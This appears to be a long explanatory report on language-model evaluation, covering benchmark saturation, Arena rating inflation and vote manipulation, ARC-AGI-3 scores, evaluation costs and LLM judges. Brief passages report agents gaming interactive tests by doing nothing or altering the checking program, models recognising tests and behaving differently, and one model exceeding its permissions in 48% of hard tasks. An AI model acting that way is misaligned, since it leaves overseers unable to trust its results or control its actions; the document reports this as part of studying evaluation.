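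Developers sometimes announce saturation themselves. OpenAI wrote on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, with a score of 98%. Test-makers then have to drop the test, as Artificial Analysis did with GPQA Diamond, or write a harder one, such as ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027.

A saturated test still contains some information, but the total score shows little of it. Suppose every leading model gets the same 900 of 1,000 items right. If one model solves 60 of the remaining 100 and another solves 70, the second is clearly better at the hard items, but their total scores are 96% and 97%. Reporting the hard items separately would help, unless the answers to those items are wrong or have leaked. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that when a test is both saturated and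 contaminated, most of its useful information comes from the few items that are still hard and that models haven't seen.

A Bradley–Terry rating computed from votes has no ceiling of this kind, because it depends on how a model compares with others, and a better model can always win more battles. But voters may stop being able to tell good answers apart. If two models both explain edema correctly and clearly, each will get close to 50% of the votes, even if one is much better at problems few users ask about.

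### Publishing the best of many ratings

New prompts protect Arena against memorised answers, but developers can raise their models' ratings in other ways. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena battles involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under code names and then published the rating of only one. Meta had 27 such versions on the site before Llama 4's release, or 43 counting those in the separate image ranking, and Google had 10.

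Publishing only the best rating inflates it even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating contains some random error and the developer picks the one with the luckiest error. For a model that wins about half of its *n* battles, the standard error of its rating is roughly

SE = 348/√*n*,

which is 11 points for 1,000 votes. The best of ten normally distributed results lies 1.54 standard errors above the average, and the best of 27 lies about 2.0 above it. The table multiplies these factors by the standard error to give the expected inflation when all versions have the same true rating:

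| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Inflation of this size could easily change the order of November's top five models, which were only 22 points apart.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two ratings benefits from this noise.

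LMArena's better argument is that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ, which the researchers chose themselves. The paper also gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table, and ties could explain the difference because they make votes less noisy.

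The inflation also shrinks as new votes come in. If a version gained 14 points by luck over its first 3,000 votes and then collects 9,000 more, the lucky gain falls to about 3.5 points. A rating that uses only the new votes contains none of it.

New votes don't remove the advantage if the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had scored highly in their own tests. The versions received ratings of 1097 and 1059, a gap that noise alone would rarely produce. LMArena considers this a benefit of its site, since it helps developers find their best model. That is true if Arena's voters want what other users want; otherwise, the developer has selected the version that best suits Arena.

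Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 on Arena from the one it released for download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version to the ranking and said it would change its rules.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received most of the data. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while a model from the small company Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together.

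LMArena and the paper give almost the same figure for open models' share of the total. LMArena objected that these models made up 40.9% and that the paper had missed many of them. The two seem to disagree because the paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%.

More battles also give a developer more prompts from Arena's users, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data to test how much this could help. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard when trained without Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The gains on other tasks were limited.

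LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's Arena rating would double or even rise. The researchers had already noted that rankings on Arena-Hard correlate at over 98% with Arena's. But a high correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that training for one test will help equally on the other. The experiment does make it likely that a model trained on Arena data learns something specific to that kind of prompt.

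The last complaint was about retired models. Arena had officially retired 47, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement. Retiring models can distort the ranking as well as the supply of data. A retired model is never compared directly with newer ones, so its rank relative to them depends on chains of older results, from a time when users may have been asking easier questions.

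Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and LMArena was defending its own business. LMArena also denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

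Arena has since adopted some of the recommendations. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out its rules as of April 2026, Arena promises to publish a list of retired models. If a developer tested a model before release, Arena marks the model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. It also corrects the ratings for differences in how often models appear. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has started.

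Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every rating, including those of unreleased versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. The rules include neither change. Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the weaker ones, and Arena still shares conversations with them. The new votes should remove most of the inflation from luck, but a developer with many versions can still choose the one that Arena's voters like best.

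### Coordinated votes

People who want a model to rank higher could also vote for it regardless of what it writes. If a model has 4,000 votes and wins half of its battles, about 120 extra wins would raise its rating by ten points. A model with the same win rate and 45,000 votes would need about 1,300. New models have fewer votes, so they are the easiest to manipulate, and they also attract the most attention.

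The attackers first have to find the model. If it appears in 2% of battles, they would need about 6,000 battles to see it 120 times, and they would have to recognise it before voting. Arena's filters stop them from asking for its name, but some models have a recognisable style, so an attacker could ask ordinary questions and guess. Requiring an account and limiting votes per person slows an attack. Arena's filter for arbitrary votes may catch some attackers, but one who votes honestly in all other battles is harder to spot.

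### Leaks and loopholes in interactive tests

Games can also leak into training data. Many of clembench's word lists come from public sources, and transcripts of finished games can be included in training data like any other text. A model that has read many successful Taboo games might learn which clues lead players to guess *winter*. Test-makers can generate new instances fairly easily, but this doesn't help if a developer generates thousands of similar games and trains on them.

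ARC Prize showed how scores on the public games in its own test, ARC-AGI-3, can be inflated. It released a program that scores 100% on all 25 of them by repeating moves that people had made. ARC Prize therefore never reports scores on the public games in its official ranking.

Interactive tests can also produce inflated scores because a program usually checks the result, and an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) may reach that result without doing the task. In Taboo, a describer could give the French word for *edema* instead of explaining the term. The clue contains no forbidden English word, and the guesser will probably succeed. If a customer-service task should leave the database unchanged, an agent that does nothing will pass. An agent with access to the test computer might find the answers or change the program that checks them.

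Test-makers can close such loopholes once they find them, for example by reading the transcripts of surprisingly good results. They can also limit in advance how much a loophole can raise a score. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that finds a two-move trick for a level that takes people 20 moves gets only slightly more credit than a good human player would.

Fixed coding tests can also let faulty programs pass, but an agent that can take many actions has more ways to find a loophole than a model that submits a single answer.

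### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be hard to prepare for. Each game shows the model a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. On each turn, the model presses one of a few keys or selects a square, then sees what changed. It gets no instructions, so it has to figure out how the game works and what the goal is. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and each is meant to differ from existing video games. ARC Prize scores leading models on 55 private games.

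Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that people can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that any one person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs. If a good human player needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model gets

(*h*/*a*)²

for that level, with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and levels that the model doesn't finish count as zero.

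ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running the test. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. These are some of the results on the private games:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
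|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July or August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The result for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder, a news site, and the standard results for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's own list gives 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the set-up, but the score must come from the adapted set-up or a similar one.

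The scoring formula exaggerates how much the models' play improved. A model that finishes every level with three times as many actions as a person scores 11%, while one that needs only 1.2 times as many scores 69%. Even so, the models clearly improved. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

ARC-AGI-1 remained a useful test of leading models from 2019 until at least 2024, whereas scores on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. Interactive tests can therefore saturate too. The comparison doesn't show that interaction makes saturation easier, because models were improving unusually fast in 2026 and FrontierMath was saturated at about the same time. Games against an opponent are less prone to saturation, since testers can always bring in a stronger opponent.

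The test still separates weaker models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so a buyer choosing among cheaper models could still learn something from the test.

The large gap between the set-ups raises the question of which score is right. OpenAI first drew attention to the issue in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense long records. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is reasonable, because an agent that loses its reasoning after every move has a disadvantage it wouldn't have in a product that keeps that reasoning.

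The standard set-up is better for comparing companies because every model works under the same conditions, while the adapted one is better for estimating a model's best performance. The choice can change which model ranks higher. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard set-up and trailed it by 2 in the adapted one.

A program that a Duke University team wrote specially for the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concludes that such programs contain their designers' solutions and don't show how well the model would handle something new. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a more general program that has the model write each game's rules as code and test them. They reached 99% with Claude models, but only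 on the public games. They also used a second model to rerun any game with a score below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the total in the same way as publishing the best of several Arena ratings.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is taking a test. Gemini 3's use of the ARC-AGI colours suggests that a model can recognise a well-known test from its format alone. This matters more for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, since knowing that a mathematics problem comes from a test doesn't solve it unless the model also remembers the answer. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when they face a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result is reassuring only if GPT-6 Astra would behave the same way when it didn't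 suspect a test.

Arena uses this problem to argue for its own approach. When it announced new funding at a $3.1 billion valuation in October 2026, it stated that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, quotes the statement and describes a new Arena ranking for alignment, meaning how far models do what people intend. The ranking covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

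Arena sells evaluations, so its statement is not independent evidence. Real users' prompts are plausibly harder to recognise as a test than a benchmark's, since a question about swollen ankles looks the same on Arena as anywhere else. But many people go to Arena to try out models, and some of them type riddles or trick questions that they would never ask an assistant at work. The developer may also know which requests come from Arena, even if the model can't detect this, and can send a special version there, as happened with Llama 4.

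Researchers could check how much this matters by sending the same real prompts to a model through Arena and through its ordinary public service. If the answers differed more than they do between two runs on the same service, either the model or its developer would be treating Arena as a test.

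## What each approach costs and whether it runs offline

Evaluating language models has four costs: building a test, running each model on it, judging the answers, and extending the test to new models, languages or tasks. The approaches differ in which of these costs most. Reference-based evaluation needs an answer key, which is expensive to write but almost free to apply. Preference-based evaluation needs no key, but every vote takes someone's time. In interaction-based evaluation, a program judges the games, so the main expense is running the models, which can be high for long games.

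The hospital may also want to run the test offline, which can mean three things. The test may need no network, so that patients' letters never leave the building. It may need no human participants, so that it can run overnight. Or it may need no model from another company, so that the results don't change when that company alters or withdraws its model. This table assumes that the tested model runs on the hospital's own computers:

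| Type of test | No network | No human participants | No other company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key with exact match | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer key with an LLM checker | if the checker runs locally | yes | rarely |
| Live votes | rarely | no | rarely |
| LLM judge in place of voters | if the judge runs locally | yes | rarely |
| Games in self-play | yes | yes | yes |
| Games with a simulated user | if the simulator runs locally | yes | rarely |

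A model available only over the internet, such as GPT-5.4, can't be used in the first kind of offline testing, whatever the test. The last column matters for reproducing results. If OpenAI retires o3-mini, for example, later HLE scores will have to come from a different grader. Downloading an open-weight checker mostly solves this problem, because nobody can change the downloaded copy.

### Fixed tests

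HLE gives a rough idea of what expert questions cost. Its prize money averaged $200 for each of the 2,500 questions. That excludes the reviewers' time, the cost of running leading models on the 70,000 submissions, and specialists' later recheck of every question. At that rate, a 300-item test for the hospital would cost $60,000, though questions about words like *edema* should be much cheaper to write than questions at the limits of academic knowledge.

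Running a model on the finished test costs roughly

items × tokens per item × price per token × repeats.

The number of tokens per item varies most. According to Hakimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 cost $15 per million output tokens in July 2026. If it answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions with a single letter each, the run costs well under a dollar. If it reasons for 6,500 tokens before each answer, it writes 6.5 million tokens, which cost about $98. Four such runs would cost $390. One such run with Gemma-4-26B, a small open-weight model priced at $0.35 per million, would cost about $2.30.

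*Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article about the test budgets of Artificial Analysis, reports that reasoning models became so expensive to test that startups and academic labs found it difficult. However, Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk, reports that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months. This year's best model may therefore still be expensive to test, even though testing last year's becomes cheap.

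Testers can save money by choosing which questions to repeat. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions from one knowledge test and 1,000 from HLE-Diamond, each asked once, and a set of 40 hard problems, each asked five times. Repeats are most useful on the 40-problem set, where randomness in a few answers could noticeably change the score. An official server grades those problems, so testers can't run that part of the suite offline, even though the questions are fixed.

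Using fewer questions also saves money. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and a model that gets 60% of them right has a standard error of 0.4 points. A random sample of 2,000 would raise the standard error to 1.1 points but cost a sixth as much. *RSI Arena* did this with SuperGPQA, another large test, but ran MMLU-Pro in full.

*RSI Arena* also reports that the whole study took about 13,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) and $5,000 in other expenses, or $47,000 in total at cloud prices. The AI researchers that trained the models used 9,785 of those hours and $1,591. That leaves about $14,000 for trial runs, the voting site, and 20 benchmarks on 22 models, counting both rounds and NVIDIA's two versions. The evaluation therefore cost at most about $630 per model. These were small models that mostly gave short answers, so the same suite would cost much more on a large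 reasoning model.

### How many votes it takes

In a vote, the expensive part is the judging, and the number of votes depends on how close the models are. Suppose that two models meet in *n* battles and the better one has an expected share *P* of the votes, which follows from the rating gap by the Bradley–Terry formula. The standard error of the observed share is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*), or about 0.5/√*n* when the models are close. For the expected lead to equal the 95% margin of error, the number of votes has to be about

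*n* = (1.96 × 0.5)²/(*P* − 0.5)² ≈ 0.96/(*P* − 0.5)².

With exactly that many votes, the result would still fall short of the margin about half the time. The last column of the table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is about twice as many:

| Rating gap | Expected share | Votes for 95% confidence | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
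| 100 points | 64.0% | 50 | 100 |
| 22 points | 53.2% | 960 | 2,000 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 2 points | 50.3% | 116,000 | 237,000 |

Halving the score gap between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to tell them apart, so ranking the leading models takes more votes as they converge. In mid-November, first and fifth place on Arena were 22 points apart. First and second were 4 points apart, and separating them would have taken at least 29,000 head-to-head votes.

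Ties lower these numbers a little. If a quarter of the votes are ties, a quarter fewer votes are needed. On a public site, any two models are rarely paired, so each is rated mainly on battles against others. Even if the others' ratings were known exactly, separating two models 10 points apart would take about 9,300 votes for each, or four times as many battles in total as pairing them directly. Each of these battles also helps to rate the opponent.

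The models' answers are a small part of the expense. Two 500-token answers cost 1.5 cents at GPT-5.4's price, so the answers for 4,600 votes cost about $70. If reading and voting takes one minute, 4,600 votes take people 77 hours, and 116,000 votes take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. At $15 an hour, the labor would cost $1,150 for the smaller set and $29,000 for the larger. The Berkeley students who checked facts before voting needed three to five minutes per battle, which would make the labor about four times as expensive.

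### Small voting sites

A small group of volunteers can still produce a useful ranking if the models differ enough. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, researchers at the University of the Basque Country trained models in different ways and asked Basque speakers to compare them. In 14 days, about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes, fewer than eight each on average. They judged the content and the quality of the Basque separately, and answered a third question if the two judgements conflicted.

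Training on ordinary Basque text raised a model's rating by over 300 points in some cases, and a dozen or so votes were enough to detect a gap of that size. The same site would have struggled to rank the leading models on Arena. The organisers also offered prizes for activity, which brought in more votes but attracted people who voted carelessly to win them. The team had to find and ban these users with automatic rules and manual checks.

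A small site can lose many of its votes to filtering. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, visitors cast 1,685 votes in ordinary battles, and 1,291 passed the quality checks. The team then left out battles in which the models had searched the web, as Arena does for its text ranking, and calculated the ratings from the remaining 795 votes, fewer than half of those cast. The 95% interval for the top new model ran from 1040 to 1154, wide enough to include the estimated rating of NVIDIA's version.

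The 2,610 accepted votes from both rounds would have cost about $5 each if the whole $14,000 for trials and evaluation had gone to the voting site. The real cost must be much lower, because part of the money went to the benchmarks and the voters were volunteers. The hospital could probably afford a few hundred votes from its own patients, which would be enough to tell a good explainer from a poor one.

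### Who pays for Arena

Arena gets its votes by giving people free access to models. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports over 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. That is between eight and nine conversations per vote, so most of the text Arena pays to generate never leads to a vote. People also vote on images, video and web pages, so each ranking uses only some of the votes. The text ranking used 9.2 million in November 2026.

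Arena makes its money by selling evaluations through a paid service called AI Evaluations, which it introduced in September 2025. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December or January. That rate is extrapolated from recent sales, so it doesn't mean Arena had earned $100 million in a year. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) describes the revenue as recurring subscription income. But Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the chief executive acknowledged the revenue depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring.

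Arena's customers are AI developers, who can test a model before release, and other businesses, which can find out which model suits their tasks. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that these customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts in their evaluations. Arena pays the companies whose models it offers, and limits the use of expensive features such as video.

This arrangement pays for far more votes than a university could collect, but Arena also earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Sacra points out that even the impression of favouritism could damage the business, because customers are paying for a judge that others trust. That gives Arena a good reason to treat developers equally, but the conflict of interest remains, which makes publishing the votes and ranking code more important.

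A large audience doesn't guarantee that someone will pay. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on the launch of Yupp, a rival that also let people compare models for free. Its chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, argued that one user's feedback might be unreliable but that combined feedback from millions would help developers improve their models. Yupp raised $33 million, offered 800 models and attracted 1.3 million users. Some AI labs paid for its data, but Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026, less than a year after launching.

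Yupp.ai's founders wrote that they "didn't reach a strong enough product-market fit", partly because models had improved so quickly, according to TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching with $33M*. A free voting site has to pay for more answers as its audience grows, whether or not developers buy the results. If the site closes, anyone who relied on its ranking can no longer add new models to it, but can still use the published votes.

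### Games on local computers

A game needs neither voters nor an outside service if the tested model plays every role. Schlangen and colleagues report that clembench's 817 text games took about 360 minutes with a 70-billion-parameter model on two A100 GPUs. That is about 12 GPU-hours, or roughly $40 at the hourly price implied by *RSI Arena*'s figures. The 560 games with images took 350 minutes with a 40-billion-parameter model on a single A100.

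Clembench can load a model from the tester's own disk through several common programs, including llama.cpp, which is popular for running models on ordinary computers. The game master checks the moves by rule, so this set-up is offline in all three senses. A developer can test an unreleased model in private and read Clembench's transcripts of the games it lost.

Commercial models are more expensive but still affordable. These are some of the costs that Hakimov and colleagues calculated from the number of tokens and the list prices, for 400 games in each language:

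| Model | English | Irish | All 30 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $30.60 | $82.50 | $1,247 |
| GPT-5.4 | $24.70 | $53.80 | $980 |
| GLM-5.2 | $5.22 | $17.40 | $255 |
| Gemma-4-26B | $0.52 | $1.00 | $18 |

The nine models cost about $2,950 in total. Each took two to four days to play in the 30 languages, and Hakimov and colleagues say they left out some European models because of time and budget.

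The median non-English language cost 31% more than English, while scores were 10% lower. One cause is how models divide text into tokens. Most of the models use about 1.4 tokens for an English word and about 3 for a Maltese one, because their developers chose the tokens to suit languages with a lot of text available. A Maltese speaker therefore pays for about twice as many tokens to say the same thing.

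Tokens per word don't fully explain the cost differences between languages. Maltese and Lithuanian need similar numbers of tokens per word, but GPT-5.4's Maltese games cost only a third more than its English ones, while its Lithuanian games cost more than twice as much as the English ones. The length of the replies and the number of turns must have differed too.

A low cost can also result from failure, because a model that breaks a rule in its first message ends the game and avoids the cost of later turns. All seven open-weight models cost less in Spanish than in English, possibly in part because some games ended early, including games in the apparently faulty version of Clean Up. Hakimov and colleagues advise reading the cost together with the share of games that a model finished.

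Games save the most when the benchmark is extended to a new language, because they need translated game files but no reference answers. Two commercial models did most of the translation, so that step wasn't entirely offline, but anyone can run the finished files without them. The errors in Romanian and Spanish suggest that the team should also have budgeted for a native speaker to play each game in each language.

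### Why long conversations cost more

A language model normally has no memory between turns. The program that runs the game sends it the whole conversation each time, and the model reads everything again before it writes the next reply. If the rules take *s* tokens and every turn adds *a* tokens, the total amount that the model reads over *T* turns is

*Ts* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2.

Suppose the rules take 500 tokens and each turn adds 200, half of them written by the model. The model reads 4,500 tokens in total over a five-turn game and 270,000 over a 50-turn game, which is 60 times as many for ten times as many turns. At GPT-5.4's prices, the long game costs about 68 cents for reading and 8 cents for writing. Most providers charge less for text that the model has just processed, and a local program can store some of the calculations, but long conversations still cost more per turn than short ones.

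A typical task for an AI agent takes 20 to 100 turns, according to Conffab's summary, so it costs more to run than Taboo, which allows at most three guesses. A program can shorten the record by replacing old turns with a summary, as the adapted set-up for ARC-AGI-3 does, but then the result also depends on how good the summary is.

The number of tokens an evaluation uses can depend as much on the kind of system being tested as on the kind of test. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had systems write literature reviews on set topics. Agents that could search and work in several steps used an average of 122,300 tokens per review, about 15 times as many as models that simply wrote one. Using more tokens didn't always lead to a higher rating. GPT-5.2 used 38,100 tokens and was rated higher overall than Sonar Deep Research, which used 322,100.

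### Language models in place of voters

The most common way to imitate human votes is to have an LLM judge compare the answers. Arena-Hard's judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, and WildBench has about 1,000 prompts. A tester can run either on a new model in an afternoon.

A language model judge is cheap to run. Comparing two answers to each of 500 prompts, once in each order, takes 1,000 judgements. If the judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 for each judgement, the total cost is about $11 at GPT-5.4's prices. Collecting 1,000 human votes would take nearly 17 hours at a minute each.

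Even with a cheap judge, an evaluation needs many prompts. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a model's win rate is about 2 percentage points, or 16 rating points. Repeats and paired comparisons help somewhat, as they do in any fixed test, but small differences between leading models can still go undetected.

LLM judges agree well with ordinary voters when the models differ a lot. Arena-Hard's rankings have had a correlation of over 98% with Arena's, and WildBench's correlation with people in *RSI Arena* was 0.95. Agreement with specialists can be much worse. Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.47 between existing LLM judges and experts on literature reviews. The judges were especially bad at assessing how well a review organised its field and whether it suggested worthwhile research.

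Some of the errors are systematic. A judge may favour the answer shown first, so test-makers repeat the comparison with the order reversed and often count a win only if the same answer wins both times. It may also favour longer answers, or answers by models from its own family. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge's preferences can change with the wording of its instructions and can give too much weight to surface features.

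Reversing the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for length, and high agreement with voters can hide that preference. Voters also tend to choose the longer answer, so a judge that favours long answers will match them better, even if the extra text adds nothing. The hospital could better test whether a judge recognises a good explanation of edema by including some long answers with a known error and counting how often the judge prefers them.

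### Votes saved for later use

Researchers can also collect votes once and keep them as a fixed dataset. Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 people who had experience writing AI papers and gave them topics in their own fields. The experts made about 3,000 comparisons between pairs of anonymous reviews, each time giving separate verdicts on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness. AI systems won 208 (23%) of the 904 decisive comparisons with reviews written by people.

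The team then published the topics, reviews and verdicts as a versioned dataset. Unlike votes on a live site, these votes are repeatable, and anyone can use the dataset to recalculate the ranking or test a new LLM judge against the experts without recruiting people.

A new model is harder to test this way because no expert has seen its reviews, so someone has to collect new votes or predict them with a language model. Zhao and colleagues built LitJudge to predict the votes by showing a language model similar comparisons that experts have already decided, along with research gaps that people had identified. Its rank correlation with the experts was about 0.79 for overall usefulness, close to the experts' agreement with one another.

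The improvement is promising, but the leaderboard has only ten entries, including the human reviews. If the correlations compare rankings of those ten, the 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.79, and about −0.2 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.47. Testing LitJudge on systems and topics not used to build it would better show how far it can replace the experts.

Saved votes also become less useful over time, because they record what people preferred among the answers available when they voted. A public dataset of votes can leak into training data, just as an answer key can. The hospital could save its patients' votes and use them to check judges for a year or two, but it would need to ask some patients again when the models or the letters changed.

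### Programs that answer a model's questions

A test can be interactive without a person or a second language model if an ordinary program can answer every question the task allows. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322 problems of this kind from programming competitions. The tested model writes a program that must find hidden information by sending queries to another program, the interactor. Each problem comes with its own interactor, so the whole test runs on a local computer.

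In one example, the interactor holds a hidden list of eight zeros and ones, and the model's program has to find the position of the third zero by asking for the sums of stretches of the list. Suppose the list is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The program asks for the sum of the first four numbers and gets 2, so they include two zeros and the third must come later. The first six sum to 4, so they also include only two zeros. The first seven also sum to 4, so the third zero is at position 7. This takes three queries, while a program that asks about one number at a time would need seven and might exceed the limit.

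If the rules of the problem allow it, some interactors decide the hidden information as they go instead of fixing it in advance. They choose each reply to leave as many possibilities open as they can while staying consistent with earlier replies, so a lucky guess doesn't help. The software also records whether a failed program gave a wrong answer, broke the format or used too many queries, so a developer can tell poor reasoning from a poor grasp of the protocol.

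Building the interactors took more work than running them. Two commercial language models drafted them, and Li and colleagues tested each draft against 15 correct and 30 incorrect solutions. Drafts that failed went back for up to three rounds of correction, and human experts then had to repair 31 of the 322. Where the rules allowed it, the team also submitted five solutions per problem to the official competition sites to check that the verdicts matched. Local interactors are valuable because sites such as Codeforces ban automatic submissions, which makes large tests there impossible.

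The running cost is low because the model writes its program once and later queries use no tokens. In a conversation, the model would have to re-read a growing history at each turn. Writing the program in advance also limits what the test measures, because the model has to plan for every possible reply and can't change its mind halfway, as it could in a conversation.

An interactor works well when every query has a definite reply. For the hospital, a program could store a patient's symptoms, medicines and worries, and let the model choose questions from a long menu. This test would run offline in all three senses and would show whether the model asks about new medicines before explaining the swelling. Testing whether the model can phrase the question so that the patient understands it would still take a person or a good simulation of one.

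## Combining the three in one evaluation

Evaluators can combine the approaches by giving every model several kinds of test, or by using a test that takes few resources to choose which models go on to one that takes more. The 2026 LM Playschool Challenge scored every entry on both games and fixed tests. That year's Teaching Monster Challenge narrowed the field in stages, starting with an LLM judge and ending with experts.

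### Training on games and testing on both

The LM Playschool Challenge asked teams to improve small models by training them on dialogue games from clembench. The teams used Playpen, a software environment built around these games, which runs them, keeps the transcripts and turns the results into training material. A model can imitate successful games, learn from pairs of good and bad moves, or play new games and learn from the outcomes. The game master already scores the outcomes, so training doesn't need an LLM judge.

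Each entry received a clemscore, which combines the share of games finished with the quality of play, and a statscore from fixed tests. The statscore was meant to detect models that learned to play the games at the expense of other abilities. The development version of these tests had 430 items from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, BBH and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

*Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) describes the challenge and one of its entries. Teams developed their models on 67 public episodes. The final evaluation had 502 public episodes, 1,272 hidden episodes of familiar kinds of game, and 360 hidden episodes from game families not in the training material.

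Li trained Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to imitate about 9,500 examples from successful Wordle games. The model still played badly, often repeating a word that the game had already rejected. Li therefore added pairs of guesses for the same point in a game, one valid and one with this kind of fault, and trained the model to prefer the valid one.

In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) started from the same model. They also trained it first on whole successful games, then split these into single moves so that it practised choosing the next move. Finally, they added about 1,100 examples that a larger model had graded or had deliberately damaged for the small model to repair. On the development games, the first stage raised the share of episodes finished from 29% to 86%. The later stages barely changed that share but raised quality from 53 to 69.

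These are the official results for the two entries and for three untrained models:

| Model | Public games | Hidden games, familiar kinds | Hidden games, new families | Fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, untrained | 10.7 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 44.2 |
| Li | 38.9 | 41.2 | 7.9 | 44.1 |
| Huq and Madhyastha | 46.7 | 46.3 | 10.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 26.7 | 34.0 | 18.0 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 31.9 | 41.1 | 24.9 | 53.9 |

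Both trained models did at least as well as an untrained model more than four times their size on familiar kinds of game, but worse than an untrained model only twice their size on new kinds. Li's model finished slightly fewer of the new games than before training (33% against 35%), and most of its gains on them came from three variants of Wordle. Its scores on the hidden episodes of ordinary Wordle were still 10 or lower.

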